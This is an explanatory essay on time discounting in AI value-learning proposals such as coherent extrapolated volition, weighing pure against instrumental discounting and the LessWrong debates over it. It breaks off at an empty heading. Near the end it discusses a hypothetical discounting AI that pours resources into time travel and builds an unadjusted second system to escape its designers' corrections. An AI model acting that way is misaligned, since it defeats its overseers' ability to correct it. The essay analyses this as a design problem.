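# Time discounting in proposals for AI to learn and extrapolate human preferences

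## What discounting is and where it enters a value-learning design

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Most people do it with money, and many do it with comfort, health and the welfare of others. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is sensible or fair. The same question now arises for proposed AI systems that would work out what people want and then act on it. Such a system may have to plan over decades or centuries, so it needs a way to weigh later benefits against earlier ones, and the people whose wishes it follows usually discount the later ones. Its designers can have it copy that discounting, remove it, or leave the matter to a procedure that works out what people would want on reflection.

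Suppose an AI that looks after a woman called Ana can spend a fixed health budget on a treatment that spares her 10 hours of pain this week, or on one that spares her 40 hours of equally bad pain thirty years from now. Both treatments are certain to work, and Ana is certain to be alive. If the AI counts every hour equally, it picks the later treatment. If it takes 5% off for each year of delay, the 40 hours count as about 8.6 hours today, so it picks the earlier one. The choice switches from the later treatment to the earlier one when the discount rate passes roughly 4.5% a year.

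### Discount functions

A discount function, d(t), is the weight given now to a benefit that arrives after a delay t. An immediate benefit has full weight, so d(0) = 1. The value of a plan is the sum of its benefits, each multiplied by the weight for its date. The discount factor is the share of the weight that remains after each period, and the discount rate is the share lost, so a factor of 0.95 a year corresponds to a rate of 5% a year.

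Two shapes of function come up again and again. In exponential discounting the weight shrinks by the same factor γ every period:

d(t) = γ^t

In hyperbolic discounting it falls steeply at first and slowly later, with a number k that sets how steeply:

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

| Discount function | Weight at 1 year | Weight at 10 years | Weight at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, 1% a year (γ = 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
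| Exponential, 5% a year (γ = 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1/19 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The 5% exponential and the hyperbola with k = 1/19 both reduce a benefit's weight by 5% in the first year. For a benefit 100 years away, the hyperbola gives about 27 times as much weight as the exponential. Even a hyperbola with k = 1, which halves a benefit's weight after one year, gives more weight to a benefit 100 years away than the 5% exponential does.

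The shape of the discount curve can matter as much as its starting rate. Under the hyperbola with k = 1/19, the weight at thirty years is about 0.39, so Ana's 40 hours count as 15.5 and the AI should buy the later treatment, whereas under the 5% exponential it should buy the earlier one. An AI that had only observed Ana's choices about the coming year could therefore infer her discount for that year perfectly and still be unable to determine which treatment she would want.

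Hyperbolic discounting also has no single discount rate. With k = 1/19, the weight drops by 5% over the first year, by 2% between years 30 and 31, and by under 1% in the hundredth year. This is why a hyperbolic discounter can make a plan and then, without learning anything new, abandon it as the date approaches, while an exponential discounter sticks to it.

These formulas don't show why the weights fall. Ana might care less about later pain simply because it is later, which is pure discounting, or because she may not live to feel it, which is instrumental discounting. In the example her survival is certain, so the 5% is pure discounting.

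### Learning what people want

Value learning is an alternative to writing down a machine's goal directly. Designers build an AI that infers what people value from evidence, such as what they choose and what they later regret, and acts on its best estimate. One technical form is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program observes behaviour and searches for a reward function, a numerical description of goals, that would explain the behaviour. If Ana puts off the dentist year after year, an IRL program looks for goals that would lead someone to do that.

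*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains the problem with a written list of principles by imagining human values as a sum of 245 separate drives. A programmer who gives an AI ten moral principles transfers, at best, rough copies of ten drives. The AI then ignores the other 235 and might, for example, keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky grants that human minds do not really work this way. Discounting fits this picture awkwardly because it is more like a multiplier on all the drives than another drive, so a mistake about it would distort everything the AI had learned correctly.

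One weakness of inferring goals from behaviour is that people often choose things they do not want. Extrapolation is meant to address this by working out what a person would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or after longer thought.

In Yudkowsky's introductory example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows where it is and gives Fred box A has not helped him.

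That extrapolation is easy because the Fred who knows about box B is nearly the same man. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the present person and the extrapolated one "distance". An extrapolated wish is at short distance if the present person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at medium distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and at long distance if the present person would find it incomprehensible.

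### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Extrapolated wishes are the wishes people would have if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

The "knew more" condition covers the diamond case. It would also cover Ana if she neglected her later health because she wrongly believed she would die at sixty.

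"Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or a better mind. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a much simpler way after another week of thought.

"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would repudiate it. Unlike the other two clauses, this one can overturn a desire that rests on no mistake of fact or reasoning. Many people who put off saving or exercise wish they were not like that, so the clause could remove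 the discount from their extrapolated preferences.

In this scheme, agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where people's wishes prove too unpredictable or self-contradictory to extrapolate, the young AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

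How the AI would compute any of this remains an open question. Yudkowsky calls the computation "the dynamic" and, in the Fred example, describes its inner workings only as "something complicated". Nobody can therefore run CEV to find out what discount rate it would produce. People who argue about how it would handle discounting have to reason from the clauses and from guesses about human psychology.

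CEV is also only meant as a start. Yudkowsky writes that its purpose is "to ask what solution we want", and the answer may be to rewrite the procedure or replace it with something other than an extrapolating AI. The programmers therefore need only a satisfactory first version. For the same reason, he wants them to leave out rules that merely seem likely to make the future pleasant. Such rules are guesses, and it is harder to remove them later than to add them later. A fixed discount rate of 5% looks like such a rule, and so does a fixed rate of zero, but a system that acts over time before it has worked out what we want has to use some rate in the meantime.

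Yudkowsky treated the details as provisional. Two days after drafting the essay, he demoted his rules about how much influence different wishes should have. He left the correction in the published text, with a remark that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

### Four places where a discount can enter

Suppose the AI has watched Ana for years, and she keeps choosing a little relief now over much more later, as someone with a 5% exponential discount rate would.

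The discount may belong in the AI's model of how Ana behaves. Any program that infers goals from choices needs an assumption about how goals lead to choices, because people are forgetful and easily tempted. If the program assumes that Ana cares equally about all her hours of pain, whenever they occur, but gives in to whatever is immediate, it will treat her choices as mistakes and buy her the later treatment, contrary to her past pattern of choices.

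The discount may instead be one of the goals that the program attributes to Ana. In that case, she is not making a mistake when she cares less about pain in thirty years, and an AI that serves her should buy the earlier treatment. Her choices can fit either reading or a mixture of the two. If about 3 of the 5 percentage points of her discount rate reflect what she wants and the rest is temptation, the 40 hours count as about 16, and the AI should buy the later treatment.

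Weighting people who live at different times raises a separate issue. Suppose the later patient is Ana's granddaughter, who is not yet born. The arithmetic is still 8.6 against 10, but the AI now favours one person over another, rather than an earlier part of Ana's life over a later part. Someone who thinks Ana may neglect her own old age can still object to that. CEV faces this issue from the start because its initial procedure draws on the wishes of people now alive. A person born in 2100 has no input at that stage, so her interests count only as far as living people care about her.

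Finally, the AI may give less weight to wishes that are distant from a person's present ones. Yudkowsky's draft rules did so, more sharply for wishes to make something happen than for wishes to prevent it. Distance here measures how hard a wish would be to explain to the present person, so even a wish about the year 3000 can be close. This is not time discounting in the ordinary sense, but it affects which discount the AI ends up with. If Ana would lose her impatience only after years of study and argument, a rule that gives less weight to distant wishes tends to make the AI keep her present discount.

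Removing the discount in one of these places may still leave it in another. For example, an AI could treat Ana's impatience about her own life as a mistake and correct it, but still give her granddaughter's pain a fifth of its full weight because most living people's extrapolated preferences favor doing so.

### How the dispute began

The moral argument against discounting is much older than the AI proposals. In a 1928 theory of how much a society should save, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out that he still included a term for it in his formulas. A person who prefers sooner to later needs a savings plan that reflects this, and a theory of what a society should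 do has to account for its members' actual preferences. Beard and Kaczmarek also suspect that "ethically indefensible" repeated the orthodoxy of the day, which came from the economist Arthur Pigou, more than it expressed Ramsey's own view. Elsewhere Ramsey wrote that he saw time in perspective, as one sees space, and that the eventual cooling of the world had almost no present value for him. His formulas therefore raised a problem that value learning would later face, which is how a theory meant to serve people's preferences should treat one that the theorist thinks is indefensible.

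CEV followed in 2004. On 21 January 2008 Yudkowsky published *Against Discount Rates*, a blog post against pure discounting. According to a summary reprinted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, he argued that people should not care less about the future than about the present. The economist Robin Hanson answered with *For Discount Rates*, arguing that anyone who wants to help people at different times should follow market rates of return, and that almost nobody cares much about the far future. Neither post settled what an AI should learn from people who discount, a question that came up in about 2010 and 2011 in comment threads on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. One commenter held that designers should put no discount into a machine's final goals, since the machine could judge for itself how far ahead it could see and act. Another replied that many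 people discount for no further reason, and that an AI that learns its values from them should end up with a discount too.

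## Discounting for its own sake and discounting for other reasons

The two LessWrong commenters disagreed partly because they had different causes of discounting in mind. If Ana discounts only because she may die first, an AI that knows her real chances of dying can work out the right weights and gains nothing by copying a rate from her behaviour. If her discount is pure, the AI has to learn it from her, because facts about medicine or mortality won't reveal it.

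### A test for pure discounting

A discount is pure only if it remains when the benefit's size, its certainty and the recipient's need are the same at both dates. Instrumental causes of discounting include the risk of dying before the benefit arrives, lost investment returns and weak foresight. Any preference for the earlier benefit that would remain without these causes is pure.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, imagine a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million because they reasonably suspect that the stranger might not pay tomorrow. If a bank they trusted already held the $1.1 million in their name, anyone who switched to waiting would have been guarding against that risk. Those who still took the smaller sum may have a pure preference for getting money sooner,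 but they may also have a debt due tonight, so the test has to hold need constant too.

Investment returns make choices about money a poor guide to whether someone has a pure discount. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $432 in thirty years, so someone who prefers $100 today to $400 in thirty years may have no pure discount. Ana's choice is between hours of pain because pain relief can't be invested. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Against Discount Rates*. He accepts discounts that come from better uses for the money or from catastrophes that might destroy the resources or the people who would use them, but he rejects the idea that clean water for a poor family in 2008 is "fundamentally 5% more important" than clean water for a similar family in 2009.

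A guarantee removes the risk only if the chooser believes it. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat doubt about whether a promised payoff will arrive as a separate discount, on top of any pure time preference. A person who distrusts the experimenter can therefore look impatient even in a study that guarantees every payment.

Many people probably discount for both kinds of reason, and then the weights multiply:

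d(t) = p(t) × s(t)

Here p(t) is the pure weight and s(t) is the probability that the benefit arrives. With a pure rate of 3% a year and a 2% yearly risk of losing the benefit, the weight after one year is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95. To an outside observer, this looks like a single discount rate of about 5%.

Tim Tyler, the commenter who opposed building discounts into machines, suggested checking whether people's discounting changes when they start living more or less dangerously. If it does, he argued, it is instrumental, and if it doesn't, it is probably basic. Another commenter pointed out that any rational person's overall rate should change with the risk, whether or not it includes a pure discount. If Ana gives up motorcycling and her yearly risk falls from 2% to 0.5%, her overall rate should fall from about 5% to about 3.5%, but that fall is no evidence about the remaining 3%. Tyler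 accepted a better version of the test, which is to calculate the curve that mortality, ageing and uncertainty alone would produce and treat any departure from it as pure discounting. This is hard to do with real people, whose choices also reflect mistakes and temptation.

### Benefits that may never arrive

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin explain the standard case with a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may come first and eat everything. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they have not arrived yet.

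If λ is constant, then in each short interval the probability that the berries are still there shrinks by a fraction λ of itself, so ds/dt = −λs. Since the berries are certainly there at the start, the solution is

s(t) = e^(−λt)

This is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). A bird that cares only about expected calories should multiply the value of the ripe berries by s(t), even if it has no preference for eating sooner. With a yearly risk of 2%, a benefit fifty years away has a weight of e^(−1), or about 0.37.

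The bird may not know how often crows come. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out what follows when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Fedus and colleagues reproduce the derivation. Suppose the chooser's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. To find the chance that the benefit survives until t, average the survival curve for each possible λ, weighted by how likely that λ is:

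s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The result is exactly the hyperbolic function, with the average risk in place of k. In the table, both choosers expect a risk of 2% a year on average, but only one is sure that the risk is 2%.

| Delay | Known risk of 2% a year | Unknown risk with a mean of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50 years | 0.37 | 0.50 |
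| 100 years | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 200 years | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The two columns barely differ at ten years. At two hundred years, the second weight is about eleven times the first, because nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the possibility that the risk was always small. If a benefit has survived for fifty years, that is evidence of a low risk, and the expected risk for the next year is then only 1%.

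The exact hyperbola depends on assuming an exponential distribution for the risk. Dasgupta and Maskin describe Sozou's uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. A gamma distribution with the same mean but half the spread gives a weight of 0.41 at fifty years, which is closer to the known-risk figure. So an AI that used this reasoning would need a defensible estimate of both the average risk and the uncertainty around it.

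Sozou's derivation does not require a dislike of waiting. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* makes this explicit by splitting his hypothesis into two assumptions, that the perceived chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay and that the reward is worth its expected value. The second assumption rules out impatience as a cause. A hyperbolic curve in someone's choices therefore does not by itself show that they are impatient or irrational. It may not show that they fit Sozou's model either because, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, a chooser in his model should become more patient as the wait passes without mishap, whereas procrastinators become less patient.

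In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. Fedus and colleagues also prove that such a program, when it faces a given distribution of hazards, assigns every plan the same value as a program that faces no hazard but has the matching discount function. Programmers usually give these programs an exponential discount, partly because it guarantees that the calculations converge. This is equivalent to assuming a known and constant risk, whether or not the programmers believe there is one.

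The equivalence no longer holds when a person can change the risk. Suppose Ana expects one unit of benefit a year for as long as she lives, and her yearly risk of death is 2%. Her expected total is 1/0.02, or 50 units. Cutting the risk to 1% would double that to 100. A woman who faced no risk but had a pure discount rate of 2% would also value her future at 50 units, but safety measures would not raise that value.

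Confusing the two kinds of discounting can also make an AI count the same risk twice. If it treats Ana's 2% discount rate as one of her basic values and also includes her 2% annual risk of death in its forecasts, it will give a benefit fifty years away a weight of about 0.14 instead of the correct 0.37.

### Tyler's list of causes

Tyler argued that several things lead an agent to discount even if nobody builds a discount into it. It may die before a benefit arrives. It ages, so it can make better use of the same benefit now than later (he would rather inherit from his grandmother while he is young and fit). It also cannot predict the distant future well and has little influence over it. All of these depend on the agent's abilities and circumstances, so an agent that stops ageing or learns to forecast better should discount less. It cannot do so if its designers have made the old rate one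 of its final goals.

The correction can be large. If the yearly risk falls from 2% to 0.1%, the weight of a benefit fifty years away rises from 0.37 to 0.95. But an AI that looks after Ana may run for centuries without increasing her chance of being alive to enjoy a treatment in thirty years. For benefits to her, the AI should use her mortality and ageing, but its own powers of prediction and influence. Tyler's argument is strongest for prediction and influence, where a capable machine could do much better than the person it serves.

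Poor prediction is the least obvious item on the list, since not knowing how large a benefit will be is no reason in itself to expect a small one. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show how it can nevertheless look like impatience. Their agents are perfectly patient and estimate a future benefit by imagining it. The mental picture is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. A sensible agent therefore does not trust the picture fully and moves its estimate towards the average for benefits of that type. If the benefit's true value is u and the usual value is μ, the agent's estimate is on average

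μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

and α is the variance of the noise after one period divided by the variance of the benefits themselves. When μ is zero, the agent behaves just like a hyperbolic discounter.

If α is 0.1 a year, D is 0.25 at thirty years. If a typical treatment spares a patient 10 hours of pain, Ana will on average value the later treatment, which would actually spare her 40 hours, at 17.5 hours. She has only underestimated its benefit, though she seems to have discounted it by more than half. By the same arithmetic, she will overrate a poor treatment, on average valuing one that would spare her 2 hours at 8 hours. Pure discounting would shrink both figures, so this difference is another way to distinguish it from errors in estimating the benefit.

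Gabaix and Laibson conclude that such discounting would vanish if people were fully informed, and that it has no bearing on what is good for them. Some of their evidence comes from monkeys, which acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task. In a foraging task with the same timing, the same monkeys hardly discounted at all, presumably because they understood that task. The discounting in the computer task fails the test for purity, but Gabaix and Laibson expect ordinary time preference to exist alongside discounting of this kind.

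The commenter who defended basic discounts accepted that a risk of death works like a discount rate, but he doubted that vaguer uncertainty does. He imagined a man who plays go in a coffee shop forever. About every six months, a small stroke turns 5% of his wins into losses, and about once a year, an insight turns 10% of his losses into wins. The commenter guessed that this gave no reason to discount, but said he had not done the maths.

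On average, the strokes turn 10% of the man's wins into losses each year and the insights turn 10% of his losses into wins, so his win rate drifts towards 50% wherever it starts. After t years, any advantage is multiplied by e^(−0.2t). If a lesson today adds 10 percentage points to his win rate, only about 1.4 of them remain after ten years. This fading is Tyler's fourth cause, weak influence over the future, and it has the exponential form that the defender doubted. But only the effects of present actions fade. A win in ten years still counts as much as a win today, and a lesson taken in ten years will help as much then as a lesson helps now.

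### Short-sighted chess programs

Tyler's favourite illustration was computer chess. A program with little computing power examines only the positions it can reach in the next few moves. It accepts a sacrificed piece because the attack that follows lies beyond its search, and it misses good sacrifices of its own. It therefore seems to value quick gains over final results. On a faster computer, it searches further ahead and appears less impatient. Tyler thought that this held for agents in general, and that designers who wrote short-sightedness into a machine's goals would prevent this improvement.

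His opponent replied that the aim in chess is to win, and that a win in fifty moves is worth as much as a win in five. He argued that how much an agent cares about the future is a separate question, which comes before choosing how to calculate. He also objected that a program that stops its search early should still estimate the final result from that point. He compared this to people who endure years of schooling because they estimate their later income, even though they cannot foresee it in detail. Tyler answered that a program short of computing power has to make do with bad estimates.

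By the test above, limited search is not a preference, because more computing power removes its effects without changing the program's goal. Tyler can fairly call the behaviour instrumental discounting, but his opponent was right that it has no bearing on whether people also discount for no further reason. Tyler conceded that an agent could have a basic discount and that natural selection had probably produced some animals with one, but he didn't notice one in himself.

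### Discounts that evolution may have made basic

The defender's best answer was that perhaps our ancestors discounted because they often died young or lost food they had saved, and natural selection turned this useful habit into a feeling. The feeling would then have an instrumental explanation, but the defender argued that it is as fundamental as any other moral instinct to the person born with it. Parental love similarly spread because it helped genes survive, but parents do not love their children for that reason, and they would not stop if they learned that it no longer helped.

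Dasgupta and Maskin give this idea some theoretical support. They assume that evolution shaped urges to produce good choices in the situations an animal usually meets, so that it doesn't have to work out each case. In an unusual situation, the urge may persist and lead to a bad choice. If the blackbird still grabs unripe berries under a net that no crow can get through, it is discounting for a risk that no longer exists.

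The test then gives different answers for natural selection and for the bird. Natural selection produced the urge to eat early only because of the crows, and the urge might weaken over many generations without them. But this bird still wants its berries early when the risk is gone, so its own discount is pure. The same may be true of people. The story is plausible, but it shows only how a basic discount could have arisen. It doesn't show how much of anyone's present discounting arose this way, or whether a person who understood the story would want to keep the feeling.

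### A paradox about the far future

A LessWrong thread from May 2011 shows what can go wrong when someone mistakes an instrumental discount for a basic one. In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) imagined a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc, so the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the square of time. He also assumed that the civilisation discounts exponentially at a rate taken from average investment returns, which halves the weight of a benefit every ten years. Exponential decay eventually outpaces this growth, so the far future counts for almost nothing. He concluded that we might not want to hand the universe to a rational agent that maximises expected utility.

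The strength of the result depends on his also assuming that the civilisation's minds run a thousand times faster than ours and discount according to their own experience of time. This puts about 97% of the value in the first five weeks. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly corrected an error in his calculation and showed that, without the speed-up, only about 3% falls in the first ten years, though about 97% still falls within the first century, when the ships have crossed a tiny part of the galaxy.

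PhilGoetz defended his discount rate as the one computed by "the collective intelligence of all the investors on Earth". Tyler doubted that interest rates reflect how much people discount. Another commenter, Steve_Rayhawk, explained why the inference from market rates to preferences might be wrong. Investors who weigh gains at different dates by the market rate of return may have a basic preference whose weights happen to match that rate, or they may want money sooner because they can invest it at that rate. While returns stay the same, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the behaviour is no evidence for the first over the second.

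An instrumental value holds only while the condition behind it holds, whereas a basic value doesn't depend on such a condition. For example, investors who discount because of high returns will stop discounting when those returns end. Rayhawk warned that anyone who mistakes an instrumental value for a basic one will extend it to cases where it no longer applies, and may then run into a paradox. He advised treating the paradox as a sign that the value may have been instrumental.

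PhilGoetz's example supports this. If resources grow with the square of time, their growth rate after t years is 2/t, which is 2% a year after a century and 0.2% after a millennium. Both are far below the roughly 7% that he took from the market. An economy limited by those resources could not keep paying 7%, so the investors would lose their reason for discounting at that rate long before their descendants had settled the galaxy, yet the paradox arises only if they keep doing so.

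Rayhawk's advice gives a reason to suspect a mistake but doesn't prove one, because a person could really have an unconditional discount with strange consequences. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in the same thread that rational agents "get to care about whatever the hell they want". An agent can be rational whether or not it discounts at the market's rate.

An AI could also make the opposite mistake. If it found that Ana is sure to survive and that the later treatment is sure to work, it might decide that she has no reason left to prefer the earlier one and buy the later one for her. But if her preference was pure, the AI would be overruling her rather than correcting an error about risk.

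## The moral objection to pure discounting, and the replies

Many philosophers think that an AI would have a moral reason not to copy even a pure discount, at least when the later benefit would go to someone else, such as Ana's unborn granddaughter. Their objection has two premises:

- Equal benefits to equally needy people matter equally, unless there is a relevant difference between those people.
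- The date at which a person lives is not, by itself, a relevant difference.

It follows that giving a person's benefit less weight only because that person lives later is unjust.

The two families in Yudkowsky's clean-water case differ only in when they live, so he compares pure discounting to racial discrimination. He suspects that pure discounting seems acceptable only because the people who do it are alive now and give themselves the greatest weight. They would object if people from the past were still around and were given more weight than them.

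The view is much older than his post. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness, and Ramsey's 1928 remark echoed this. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference, as Mogensen (2019) notes in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, lists about two dozen works that reject pure time preference, although he defends a version of it.

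Most of the argument is about the premise that dates are irrelevant. The philosopher Simon Caney supports it by pointing out that being born later does not make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing. Gregory Kavka asks why a person's location in time should affect their claim to help when their location in space does not. Derek Parfit, in a 1984 book and a 1992 paper with the economist Tyler Cowen, considered whether people could give later generations less weight because their ties to them are weaker. He accepted that people may favour their own children but denied that this could justify a standard discount rate.

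Economists' recommendations about climate change depend heavily on the pure discount rate they choose. William Nordhaus used 1.5% a year, which gives a benefit a century away about 22% of the weight of the same benefit today. Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, which gives it about 90%. He included the 0.1% only to allow for the risk of human extinction.

The objection is weaker within a single life. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that anyone who values satisfying people's preferences must also count their preferences about timing. These may be irrational, but so are other preferences, such as caring about the New York Knicks. This defence does not extend to trades between generations, because those involve different people.

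### How the unfairness compounds

Yudkowsky also argues that a discount rate that looks modest has monstrous results over long periods. He multiplies the weight of a harm by 0.95 for each year of delay, so saving one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later, or of a googol (10^100) people after about 4,490 years. These figures are correct, though dividing by 1.05 each year, another common meaning of "5%", would give 131 people after a century.

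Yudkowsky then applies the same rate backwards to 1600, when the Inquisition burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno. Over the 408 years to 2008, one person in 1600 comes to equal 1,226,786,652 people in 2008. He concludes that anyone who would not burn that many people to save Bruno does not have a pure discount rate of 5%. The equivalent number for 2026 is about 3.1 billion.

The table shows how many later people count as much as one earlier person under three of the discount functions from the first section.

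| Gap between them | Exponential, 5% a year | Exponential, 1% a year | Hyperbolic, k = 1/19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 169 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 408 years | 1.2 billion | 60 | 22 |
| 4,490 years | 10^100 | 4 × 10^19 | 237 |

The most extreme numbers therefore count specifically against exponential discounting. A hyperbolic discounter can start at 5% a year and still refuse to let a thousand people suffer in the distant future to spare one person now. Yudkowsky separately objects that hyperbolic discounting is inconsistent over time. But the discrimination objection applies to all three columns, since even a ratio of 2.7 people to one is unfair if they differ only in date.

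Another reply to the Bruno case is that someone may care most about the present and less about both the past and the future. Bruno would then have less than a billionth of the weight of a person alive now, and nobody with this outlook would want to burn anyone to save him. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that people do care little about the dead. Many of the dead wanted to be remembered and revered, and we rarely do this for them, though it needs no time machine. This reply avoids the absurd trade but does not remove the unfairness, because a person with the same outlook in 1600 would have let more than a billion people burn in 2008 to save Bruno.

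### An AI that tries to reach the past

Yudkowsky reports that the researcher Carl Shulman drew a more practical conclusion from extending the discount into the past. An AI with a 5% discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to devote all its resources to time travel, perhaps by searching for wormholes into the past.

Suppose the AI gives a benefit delivered T years ago 0.95^(−T) times the weight of the same benefit today. It can spend its resources on that benefit today, or on research that has a probability p of delivering it T years ago. It should choose the research whenever

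p × 0.95^(−T) > 1

If p is one in a billion, the AI only has to aim more than 404 years back. If p is one in a googol, it has to aim about 4,490 years back. Even if it could go no further than the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, the weight there would have over 300 million digits. An AI without a pure discount might also find time travel useful, since resources sent into the past would have longer to grow, but it would not value a benefit more just because it came earlier.

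Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* that the problem can arise even if the AI gives no extra weight to dates before its launch. Suppose the AI gives full weight to launch day and 10% less to each calendar year after that. After about 66 years (Armstrong says 70), anything it does has only a thousandth of the weight it would have had on launch day. If the AI then sees a 0.1% chance of getting back to launch day, trying to do so is worth as much as anything else it could do, and soon worth more. On launch day it would already have wanted its later self to search for a time machine, so its preferences have not changed.

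A commenter objected that p should measure how much an extra hour of research would raise the chance of achieving time travel, not the chance that time travel is possible. This is correct, and it makes p much smaller. But the weight grows exponentially with T, so a small p only means that the AI has to aim further back. The incentive disappears only if p is exactly zero or something limits how much the past can be worth.

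Armstrong proposes to fix this by continually moving the peak of the discount curve to the present. This relies on corrigibility, which here means that designers can change the AI's goals without giving it a reason to resist, because they compensate it, in its own units of value, for whatever it loses by the change. At each adjustment, the designers either set the weight of past dates to zero or make it decrease with distance into the past, as it does with distance into the future. If they do this continually, the AI never values any past date more than the present.

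Repeatedly moving the peak of the discount curve to the present removes the AI's incentive to travel into the past itself. If the curve is exponential, this doesn't affect ordinary planning, because it multiplies all future weights by the same number and so leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. But Armstrong admits that the fix is imperfect. Today still has more weight than any later date, so the AI would gain if someone from the future brought resources back to today. Because the AI will stop caring about this after the next adjustment, it has a reason to build a second system now, one that nobody adjusts, and set it to work on time travel.

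To limit this, Armstrong suggests a cap on how much value the AI can count at any one moment, which designers could raise over time. The cap makes a visit from the future less attractive, but it also makes the AI indifferent to any genuine benefit above the cap. The repair therefore depends on corrigibility working every time and on a cap that may distort other decisions, and it only reduces the danger. It also does not address the unfairness. With a 5% discount, an AI whose designers adjust it every second will still value one person today above 168 people a century from now.

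In reply, a participant in the discussion defended the adjustment only for AI designs that need a discount as a practical tool, and said that other designs should not use one.

### Hanson's asteroid deflector

In *For Discount Rates*, Hanson argues that people who want to help others should give them what those others would choose for themselves, and that this leads to discounting even if the helper has no favourites. He does not claim that an earlier date makes a person more important.

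He imagines a billionaire who builds a device to deflect asteroids. The device cannot protect everywhere completely, so the billionaire first gives every place on Earth the same protection and publishes the cost of adding or removing a unit at each place. Rich cities towards the poles offer more than this cost for extra protection. Accepting their offers benefits them and raises money to help others. Poor, thinly populated places near the equator ask for less protection in exchange for a large share of the money saved, which also makes them better off. The polar cities end up with much more protection than the equatorial deserts, even though the billionaire never preferred one place to another. The original protection was in effect a gift of wealth, which the recipients spent as they liked.

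Hanson then changes the example from places to dates. The billionaire now builds a "disaster deflector", which protects people at different times from dangers such as global warming or rampaging robots. People at some future date might prefer money to protection, and the billionaire can provide that money by investing today. Suppose a sea wall costs $1 million now and will prevent $50 million of damage in a hundred years. Invested at 5% a year, the same $1 million would grow to about $131 million. The people of that time could pay for all the damage and have $81 million left, so the billionaire should invest instead of building the wall. After all such adjustments, the billionaire's plan is consistent with market rates of return.

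Hanson concludes from this that the best way to help people in the far future is usually to invest for them and let them spend the money as they wish. Helping them this way should also be very cheap, because at 2% a year a sum grows by a factor of about 10^103 in 12,000 years. Even with only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone will be there to receive it, the expected return is more than a googol to one.

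Hardly anyone invests this way, and Hanson infers that hardly anyone cares about people in the far future. If many people did, they would save so much that returns would fall. He suspects that those who support policies for the far future want to control it and have future people admire their foresight, rather than make those people richer. The law also makes such investing harder. Courts won't enforce many kinds of terms in wills, and charities have to spend part of their capital every year, which stops their funds from growing large. He thinks removing such barriers might be the best way to help the far future, but that few people care enough to try.

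In one variant of the story, the builder represents a group of places instead of spending a private fortune. Hanson says that this builder should not assume that the members want to make gifts to others. An AI that acts for everyone now alive is in a similar position, so his argument implies that if these people care little about the year 3000, the AI should too.

The part of his reply that advises investing supports only an instrumental discount, which Yudkowsky accepts. Only the other part, the claim that people don't care, would give the AI a pure discount.

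### What market returns leave out

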